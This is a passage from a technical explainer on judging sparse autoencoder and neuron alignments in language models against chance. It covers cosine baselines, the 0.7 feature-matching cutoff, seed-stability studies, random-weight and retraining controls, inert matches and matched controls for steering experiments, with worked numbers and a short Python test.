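A ratio of 4 is impossible in the first three rows, and it would be unimpressive in the last. Liu found that SAEs on Pythia-410M, a language model of width 1,024, reached an MMCS 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline. Those ratios are much higher than the arithmetic model's 2.44, even though the underlying cosines are lower. The largest dictionary had ten times as many features as the activations' effective rank. That rank can't exceed 1,024, so the dictionary had at most 10,240 features and its MMCS was at most about 0.6, compared with 0.73 for the arithmetic model.

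A fairer scale is (MMCS − c₀)/(1 − c₀), which is 0 at chance and 1 for identical dictionaries. On this scale, the arithmetic model scores 0.61 and Pythia-410M at most about 0.5.

### The 0.7 cutoff

To count shared features instead of averaging over them, researchers need a cutoff, and many use a cosine of 0.7. Paulo and Belrose match features once by their decoder directions and once by their encoder directions, which determine when a feature activates. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7.

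By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Larger dictionaries shared a smaller percentage, as in the LessWrong post, while longer training increased the overlap. Adding seeds slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

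These percentages don't depend on the chance baseline. At Llama 3 8B's width of 4,096, a random direction's best match among 131,072 others has a cosine above 0.077 only 5% of the time. Even the largest cosine among all 17 billion pairs exceeds 0.107 only 5% of the time. The 0.7 cutoff is a standard for calling two features the same, so the 70% of features that don't meet it can still have matches far above chance.

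A cutoff of 0.7 is also loose. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees, and only 49% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. If two features each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third, their cosine with each other can be as low as 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, so two perpendicular features can both count as "the same" as the third. With any cutoff below 1, two features can match a third without matching each other, although at a cutoff of 0.9 their cosine is at least 0.62.

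Paulo and Belrose give examples of feature pairs, one feature from each SAE, at several levels of similarity. At a cosine of 0.97, both features respond to adverbs of frequency, and at 0.75, both respond to percent signs. At 0.27, one feature responds to articles and other common words in legal language, and the other responds to punctuation and short connecting words. These examples illustrate the 0.7 cutoff but can't validate it, because the researchers chose pairs above it in which both features had good explanations and pairs below it in which only one did.

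The pair at 0.27 is nevertheless far from random. With 32,768 candidates in 768 dimensions, a random direction would have a match that close about once in two billion searches. Another example has a cosine of 0.10, which is lower than almost any random direction's best match. The matching was one-to-one, so that feature's closer candidates were probably assigned to other features.

The choice between one-to-one matching and nearest neighbors usually makes little difference at this cutoff. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of features either way. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues found that the sets of features selected by the two methods overlap by 97.8%. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used nearest neighbors with the same 0.7 cutoff, but called a feature stable only if it had a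 match in all the other seeds.

Requiring agreement between encoders and decoders makes much more difference. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of features had a decoder match above 0.7, and the MMCS was 0.48, with a chance level of about 0.13. These two figures would fit a dictionary in which about half the features match at 0.85 and the rest are at chance, but only 1.7% of features met Paulo and Belrose's full definition.

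Jedryszek and Crook also found that penalizing large weights raised the strict share from under 2% to about 35% of active features in SAEs on Pythia-70M. In one such SAE, the penalty reduced the number of active features from 16,384 to 1,699. A smaller dictionary has a lower chance level, so chance can't explain the improvement. But smaller dictionaries tend to have a larger share of reproducible features, and the researchers suspect much of the benefit comes from the smaller size.

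### Features between chance and 0.7

A best match of 0.4 or 0.5 can mean that the other SAE has split a feature into several more specific ones. Suppose a direction is the sum of k perpendicular directions of equal length in the other dictionary. Its cosine with each of them is 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two, 0.58 for three and 0.50 for four. A feature split three ways therefore fails the 0.7 test, even though the other dictionary can reconstruct it perfectly.

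One can test for this by measuring how much of a feature's squared length its few nearest neighbors capture together. They capture 100% for the feature split three ways, but only about 5% for a random direction in 768 dimensions when the three nearest are chosen from 16,384 random directions. Searching all groups of three would find a better fit by chance than taking the three nearest, so that search needs its own baseline.

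Two SAEs can also learn features in the same subspace without learning the same features. If each SAE placed 20 features in random directions within the same ten-dimensional subspace, the median best match would be 0.57, far above the chance level for the full space but below 0.7.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, using the same data in the same order and changing only the initial weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match of at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. Raising the cutoff made fewer features stable but didn't change the ranking of SAE types.

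The unstable features occupied a smaller part of the space than the stable ones, with an effective rank of 59–65% of the model's width compared with about 80%. The main directions of their subspace in one SAE also described the unstable features of the other SAEs well. Gerasimov and colleagues then built an artificial dataset with 80 ordinary features and 20 features confined to a plane. The ordinary features reappeared almost every time, and those in the plane only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared subspace can produce unstable features, but the researchers do not claim that it explains all the unstable features in GPT-2.

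A third possibility is that many decoder directions in both dictionaries point partly toward the average activation, much as the vectors in a token vocabulary share a common direction. This may happen if the average is large. Rotating one dictionary around that common direction then gives a better baseline than a random dictionary.

Features can behave similarly even when their decoder similarity is low. In Patil and colleagues' networks, decoder similarity was close to chance, but each feature had a counterpart in the other SAE whose activations correlated with its own at 0.81 to 0.86. They conclude that the features' behavior is reproducible even though their directions are not. However, each correlation is the highest of 512 candidates, and they report no random baseline for it. The network's activity has an effective rank of only 2.7 to 5.5. In five dimensions, the closest of 512 random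 directions to a given direction typically has a cosine of 0.96 with it. This isn't the right baseline for SAE activations, which are not simple linear readings, but it shows how easily a high correlation could arise by chance.

### Controls that share the training recipe

SAE training might produce similar directions whatever the model has learned, and a comparison with a random dictionary can't rule this out. A stricter control trains SAEs in the same way on a model with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this with GPT-2, the share of features that were stable across seeds fell sharply over a wide range of cutoffs. Agreement between seeds therefore revealed a difference between the trained and random-weight models that automatic explanation scores can miss.

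Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, used the same control to study how evenly a dictionary's directions share the available space. On their scale, a perfectly even dictionary scores 1. Random dictionaries scored at most 1.0005, SAEs trained on a randomly initialized model scored 1.004 to 1.007, and 40 published dictionaries scored 1.006 to 1.20. SAE training alone thus raised the score slightly above the random baseline, and what the model had learned accounted for most of the remaining excess.

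This control also helps when a dictionary looks learned only because it reconstructs well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs whose decoders stay frozen at random values, and these SAEs come close to ordinary ones on standard scores. Two such decoders with different seeds would agree only at the chance level.

### Changes across checkpoints

Researchers also use dictionaries to track features as a model changes. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) trains SAEs on successive checkpoints of a model. A 2024 post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adapts a dictionary separately to new data and to a fine-tuned model to distinguish their effects. Each SAE usually starts from the weights of the previous one, so feature 17 in one dictionary develops from feature 17 in the previous one.

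When an SAE is retrained from an existing dictionary, each feature starts with a cosine of exactly 1 with its earlier version. A cosine of 0.9 after retraining is far above chance but may still represent a large change, so a random dictionary is the wrong baseline. The comparison is difficult because the SAE's features keep changing during training, even if the model does not.

*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, the data release for the paper *Retraining Is the Confound*, measures how much retraining alone moves an SAE's features. The researchers train the original SAE again, using the same recipe, on activations from the unchanged model, so any drift must come from retraining. Suppose a feature's cosine with its earlier version falls to 0.900 when the SAE is retrained on a new model checkpoint, and to 0.905 when it is retrained on the unchanged model. The drifts, measured as 1 minus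 the cosine, are 0.100 and 0.095, so retraining alone would produce 95% of the apparent change.

In layer 18 of the model studied, with SAEs that learn an activation threshold for each feature, retraining accounted for 95.1% of the feature movement. Features that never moved distorted the comparison, and adjusting for them reduced the share to 91.3%. An analyst who skipped the control would have attributed nearly all of that movement to fine-tuning.

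The control must also have as many retraining steps as the original procedure, because drift can accumulate. For a model followed through seven checkpoints, the researchers therefore retrained SAEs seven times in a row on the unchanged model. They repeated the single-step control with about a dozen seeds per layer, which is enough to estimate average drift. But if one feature is compared only with its own retrained copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.08, so a claim about that feature would need more seeds or a null pooled over similar features. The researchers also varied the seed only for SAE training. Every fine-tuned SAE followed the same sequence of model checkpoints, so the experiment can't show how much the results would vary if someone fine-tuned the model again.

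## Deciding whether an above-chance alignment matters

Training may have shaped a neuron even if its best match falls below the chance threshold. A match far above the threshold may still have no effect on what the model does.

### Learned alignments that the best match misses

Suppose a neuron in GPT-2 small promotes 40 tokens equally, and the vectors of these tokens are at right angles to one another. The neuron's write vector is their sum, scaled to length one, so its cosine with each is 1/√40 = 0.158. This is below 0.175, the threshold for the best match in the vocabulary. The neuron passes only if its cosine with one of the other 50,217 tokens happens to exceed the threshold, which occurs about 5% of the time, as it does for a random vector. The best-match test therefore cannot distinguish this write vector from noise, even though everything in it is learned.

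The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect. An equal blend of k tokens has a cosine of 1/√k with each of them, so a test with threshold t can detect blends of at most 1/t² tokens.

| Test in GPT-2 small | Threshold | Largest blend detected |
|---|---|---|
| One token named in advance | 0.071 | about 200 tokens |
| Best of the vocabulary | 0.175 | 32 tokens |
| Best over all neurons and all tokens | 0.237 | 17 tokens |

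Blends of more tokens can be detected in wider models. In a model with 4,096 dimensions and the same vocabulary, the best-match threshold is about 0.076, and the largest detectable blend is about 170 tokens.

Counting the tokens beyond a lower threshold detects the blend easily. A random vector drawn evenly from all directions has an absolute cosine above 0.15 with 1.5 tokens on average, while the blended neuron has about 41 such tokens. If tokens were independent, a count of five would already be significant at the 5% level. Real tokens cluster, which makes large counts more likely, but however they are arranged, at most 1.5/40, or 3.8%, of random directions can have 40 or more tokens above 0.15. The analyst must fix the threshold beforehand, and must center the token vectors because a neuron that leans toward the vocabulary's mean also has a high count.

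A second option is to name a group of tokens in advance, such as 40 country names, and measure the share of the write vector's squared length that lies in the subspace they span. For a random vector this share averages 40/768, or 5.2%, and exceeds 7.2% one time in twenty. For the blended neuron it is 100%. The test also works when the blend is only a small part of the neuron. If 10% of the squared length lies in the subspace, spread equally across the 40 tokens, the cosine with each token is 0.05, too low to pass even the test for a single named token. But only about one random vector in 4,000 has a share as high as 10%.

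```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import beta

def subspace_test(v, B):
    # v: write vector (d,)   B: token vectors named in advance (k, d)
    k, d = B.shape
    Q, _ = np.linalg.qr(B.T)
    share = np.sum((Q.T @ v) ** 2) / np.sum(v ** 2)
    return share, beta.sf(share, k / 2, (d - k) / 2)

def count_test(v, E, t=0.15, draws=5000, seed=0):
    # E: all token vectors (V, d), centered, then scaled to length one
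    def count(u):
        return np.sum(abs(E @ u) > t * np.linalg.norm(u))
    rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
    null = np.array([count(rng.standard_normal(len(v))) for _ in range(draws)])
    return count(v), (1 + np.sum(null >= count(v))) / (draws + 1)
```

The subspace test is valid only if the choice of tokens doesn't depend on the neuron. The 40 tokens nearest to a random vector span a subspace that contains about 40% of the vector's squared length, so an analyst who picks the tokens from the neuron's top list will nearly always find a "significant" group.

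### Near-perfect matches that never activate

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied the opposite error in a toy network that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions, representing 22 well and dropping the rest. Bal trained SAEs with 128 decoder directions on the network's activations and matched each true feature to the decoder direction with the largest absolute cosine. Bal then presented each feature alone, set the matched direction's activation to zero, and measured the ablation specificity, which is the ratio of the drop in that feature's output to the average change in the other outputs.

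In a well-trained SAE, all 22 features had a match with a cosine of at least 0.90, and the median specificity was 134. But two of the matches, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, were causally inert, meaning the matched direction never activated when the feature was present. In a deliberately poor SAE, 3 of 18 such matches were inert, with cosines between 0.986 and 0.9995.

Chance doesn't explain cosines this high. With 128 candidates in 8 dimensions, a random direction's best absolute match is typically 0.83, and about 11% of random directions pass the 0.90 threshold, but only about one in five billion reaches 0.9997. The inert matches arose because the search ignored sign. The toy network stores some pairs of features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE learns a single decoder direction for the pair. SAE activations can't be negative, so this direction activates for one feature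 and never for its opposite. All five inert matches were to the opposite feature, and a signed search would have rejected them.

These directions could still be useful for steering a feature, even if they are useless for monitoring it. Forcing one of them to a negative value raised the output of the feature it never responded to, and changed that output 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs.

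Among matches that activated, the correlation between cosine and log ablation specificity was 0.859 in the good SAE (21 matches, approximate 95% interval 0.68 to 0.94) and 0.471 in the poor one (18 matches, 0.01 to 0.77). Bal concludes that cosines are least reliable in the dictionaries that most need checking. Given these intervals, the evidence that the correlations differ is moderate, and it comes from one SAE of each kind.

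The paper's 77% figure needs more caution. The abstract reports that up to 77% of features passing the 0.90 bar were inert. In the detailed results, 77% of all 22 matches in an earlier run of the poor SAE were inert, and the paper names only one inert match above the bar. SAEs with that setting recovered an average of 11% of features, the same as random directions would, so most of the inert matches were already poor matches.

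A toy network can show that near-perfect but inert matches exist, but not how common they are in language models. Opposite pairs may be much more common when 22 features share 8 dimensions than in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions. Bal also tested a published GPT-2 small SAE on 83 concepts, estimating each concept's direction from example prompts and lowering the threshold for a match to 0.5. Seven concepts had a match, and one of those matches was inert. One in seven is compatible with a true rate from below 1% to 58%.

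### Random directions that score well

Researchers often justify an SAE's directions by citing its scores on standard tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* examines how well an SAE can score on these tests when its directions cannot be freely trained. The main comparisons use Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, and SAEs with 73,728 features.

The best restricted SAEs came close to ordinary ones on three tests. In the interpretability test, one language model describes a feature and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. Restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and ordinary ones 0.90. Sparse probing tests how well the single most relevant feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, and the scores were 0.69 for restricted SAEs and 0.72 for ordinary ones. Causal editing tests whether swapping feature activations changes one fact about a city and leaves others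 alone. Restricted SAEs scored 0.73 on it and ordinary ones 0.72.

No single restricted SAE did this well on everything, as results for one SAE type show.

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions within a cosine of 0.8 of random starts | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen at random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
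| Encoder frozen at random directions | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

An SAE with a frozen decoder nearly matches the fully trained SAE on sparse probing, even though its decoder directions have no learned alignment with individual features. The probing score depends on when features activate, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was still trained. The test also picks the best of tens of thousands of features, and with that many, some will predict the concept by chance. A good probing score is therefore no evidence that a decoder direction is learned. Freezing the decoder did lower the score on causal editing, which uses the decoder, from 0.72 to 0.55.

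The version with the near-frozen decoder is not fully random, because each direction can turn up to 37 degrees from its starting vector (a cosine of 0.8). A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. Among 73,728 random starts, the nearest to a given feature typically has a cosine of 0.09 with it and could reach 0.67. By the paper's calculation, the chance of a feature lying within the permitted region around any start is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out an exact match with a typical feature, but not a strong partial one. Comparing two such dictionaries trained from different seeds would help show how much they learned. The typical best match between them would have a cosine of about 0.09 if their directions were unrelated, and could reach about 0.45 if both had turned fully toward the same features.

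The trained SAEs also had a small but real advantage. Across two models and three layers, they were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for sparse probing, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. In one Gemma layer, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on causal editing, so the test could hardly distinguish good directions from bad ones there.

Learned features clearly outperform random ones on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced an SAE's encoder with 131,072 random directions and adjusted the random encoder so that the same number of features were active on average. On matching terms between biomedical vocabularies, the learned features scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random ones, on a scale where 1 means always ranking the right answer first. The random features also did worse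 than the model's unprocessed activations.

*Sanity Checks* also tested recovery directly, by generating data from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of four SAE types explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most common. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type matched only 3 with a cosine above 0.8. A random direction's highest cosine with any of the 3,200 features is typically 0.34, so matches above 0.8 are real recoveries. Good reconstruction therefore does not imply alignment with the true features. However, the synthetic features activated independently, unlike those of real text, and TopK's advantage disappeared on real activations.

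### Random models with interpretable features

Heap and colleagues randomized the language model instead of restricting what the SAE could learn. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, and scored 100 features from each SAE for interpretability in a similar way. The scores for trained and random weights overlapped in the largest model, while the gap was wider in small models. Scores fell to chance only when each occurrence of a token received a new random embedding.

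An SAE can learn real structure from a language model with random weights. The model processes each token consistently, so its activations for "nature" have something in common that a decoder direction can capture. That direction may match the data far better than chance even though the model has learned nothing.

Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update* accept the result but attribute it largely to the scoring method. One points out that the sampled features from random models respond to single tokens, which makes them the easiest to describe. The thread also quotes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic researchers found many single-token features in a random one-layer model but could make little sense of the others. Heap and colleagues' own data support this explanation. In trained models, features in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, while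 in random models they stay tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that average interpretability scores can miss differences between SAEs trained on random and trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that agreement across seeds does distinguish trained models from random ones.

The choice of benchmark matters too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited a standard set of SAE tests and found two that should not be used at their normal settings. A version of sparse probing was the most reliable test, but even it was poor at distinguishing variants of the same SAE design.

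### Untrained and retrained controls

Before claiming that an alignment matters, an analyst can first repeat the whole search on the model's initial weights. If the untrained model gives an equally strong result, the result is not evidence of learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests intermediate controls, such as randomizing a single block or using a partly trained checkpoint, which help locate the source of an effect.

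The next control is a model trained from another seed. Neuron numbers don't correspond across seeds, so the analyst has to search the new model for any neuron that matches the same token. For a model the size of GPT-2 small, the search covers 36,864 neurons and the threshold is 0.173. If no neuron passes, the original alignment may still be learned, but there is less reason to think that this kind of model needs it. The blended-token example is a reason for caution, because the second model may spread the same function over several neurons.

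### Predictions on held-out text

An interpretation should predict something about text that wasn't used to form it. If a neuron seems to promote "dog", the analyst can write down what kinds of passages should activate it, then check this on new text. The baseline is a description written the same way from a random vector's top tokens. If that description predicts the neuron's behavior equally well, the neuron's own top tokens didn't improve the prediction.

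When a direction is estimated from data, the analyst can check it by estimating it twice on separate examples. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) estimated a direction for derailed responses from each half of its examples, and the two estimates had a cosine of 0.82. A cosine near the chance level would have meant that the direction mostly reflected the particular examples used.

Even a direction with a clear effect can fail on new data. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) used 1,024 new factual claims to test directions meant to make models more truthful. The effect on answer scores held up in one of three models, and accuracy did not reliably improve in any. Such a result should lower confidence in the label "truthfulness", though the direction may still have a narrower effect.

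### Activation agreement

A useful check before any intervention is whether the component is active when it should be. Bal measured how often a matched feature activates when its concept is present, which took only one pass through the encoder and would have caught all five inert matches by itself. For a neuron whose write vector points toward "dog", positive activations should be more common where "dog" is a likely next word. If the neuron never activates there, the match has little to do with how the model predicts that word. If its activations there are negative, it suppresses the word.

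The baseline for a pair of components is a set of random pairs selected by the same rule as the real pair, as in Wang's test of wired neurons. If the real pair's correlation is no higher than this baseline, the geometry is the only evidence that the two components work together.

### Interventions against matched directions

The strongest test is to change the model and measure its output. For write vectors, that output must be the final probability, after all later layers have run, because measuring only the neuron's direct contribution to a token's score would repeat the weight analysis.

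Adding any large vector to a model's activations disturbs the model, so a direction's effect needs to be compared with that of other directions, usually a random direction of equal length. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a direction for switching from English to Chinese produced 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for the random control. But a single random direction is a poor control because it can have an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the share of social events in generated stories by 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points at the two highest steering strengths.

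Equal length also doesn't mean an equal disturbance. The usual measure of disturbance is the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's output probabilities don't change and grows as they move apart. For a small step of size c along a unit vector v, it is about

½ · c² · vᵀFv,

where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is in each direction. Real activations vary mostly along a limited set of directions, and the model tends to be more sensitive to those. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore drew pairs of artificial activations with the mean and covariance of real ones and used the difference between each pair as a control direction. These controls changed GPT-2 small's predictions more than isotropic directions did. SAE features always beat the isotropic controls but only sometimes beat the matched ones. An earlier finding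 that SAE reconstruction errors were unusually harmful also largely disappeared.

Luo and colleagues went further and scaled every direction to cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. They then compared a steering direction in Qwen3-14B with 960 controls, grouping the controls by their cosine similarity to the steering direction.

| Average cosine with the steering direction | Share of its effect |
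|---|---|
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Directions unrelated to the steering vector produced over a quarter of its effect, and directions at a cosine of 0.30 to it (73 degrees away) produced nearly three quarters. Steering can therefore show that a direction matters without showing that it is the right one. The table covers one behavior in one layer, and the groups mix different kinds of control, so the percentages may not hold in other cases.

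Controls can also be too similar to the direction they are meant to test. One control family reused the example pairs behind the steering direction but randomly reversed the difference within each pair. If all the differences lay along one line, their randomly signed sum would too, and scaling it to a standard size would restore the original direction or its opposite. In practice, a quarter of these controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering direction. The steering direction beat every isotropic control, but four of the 320 reversed-pair controls beat it, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it. They are poor evidence against the steering direction because they are nearly the same direction. Reporting each control's cosine with the tested direction makes this overlap visible.

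*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used three controls: one matched for length, one matched for KL divergence, and one made from the training examples with shuffled labels. All three averaged close to zero, compared with a gain of 0.124 for the real directions. The paper concludes that the effect is specific to the learned direction, but it does not conclude that this direction is the model's only representation of the behavior.

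If matched directions do as well as the tested one, analysts should be much less confident that the tested direction has a specific role, whatever its cosine. An ablation that has no effect is weaker evidence against such a role, because other parts of the model may take over the same function. In *Steering the Language Axis*, removing the language direction in early and middle layers hardly changed the share of Chinese characters, while removing it at layer 24 cut the share from 89% to 18%. An analyst who sees no effect should try other layers and remove similar components together before concluding that the alignment does nothing.
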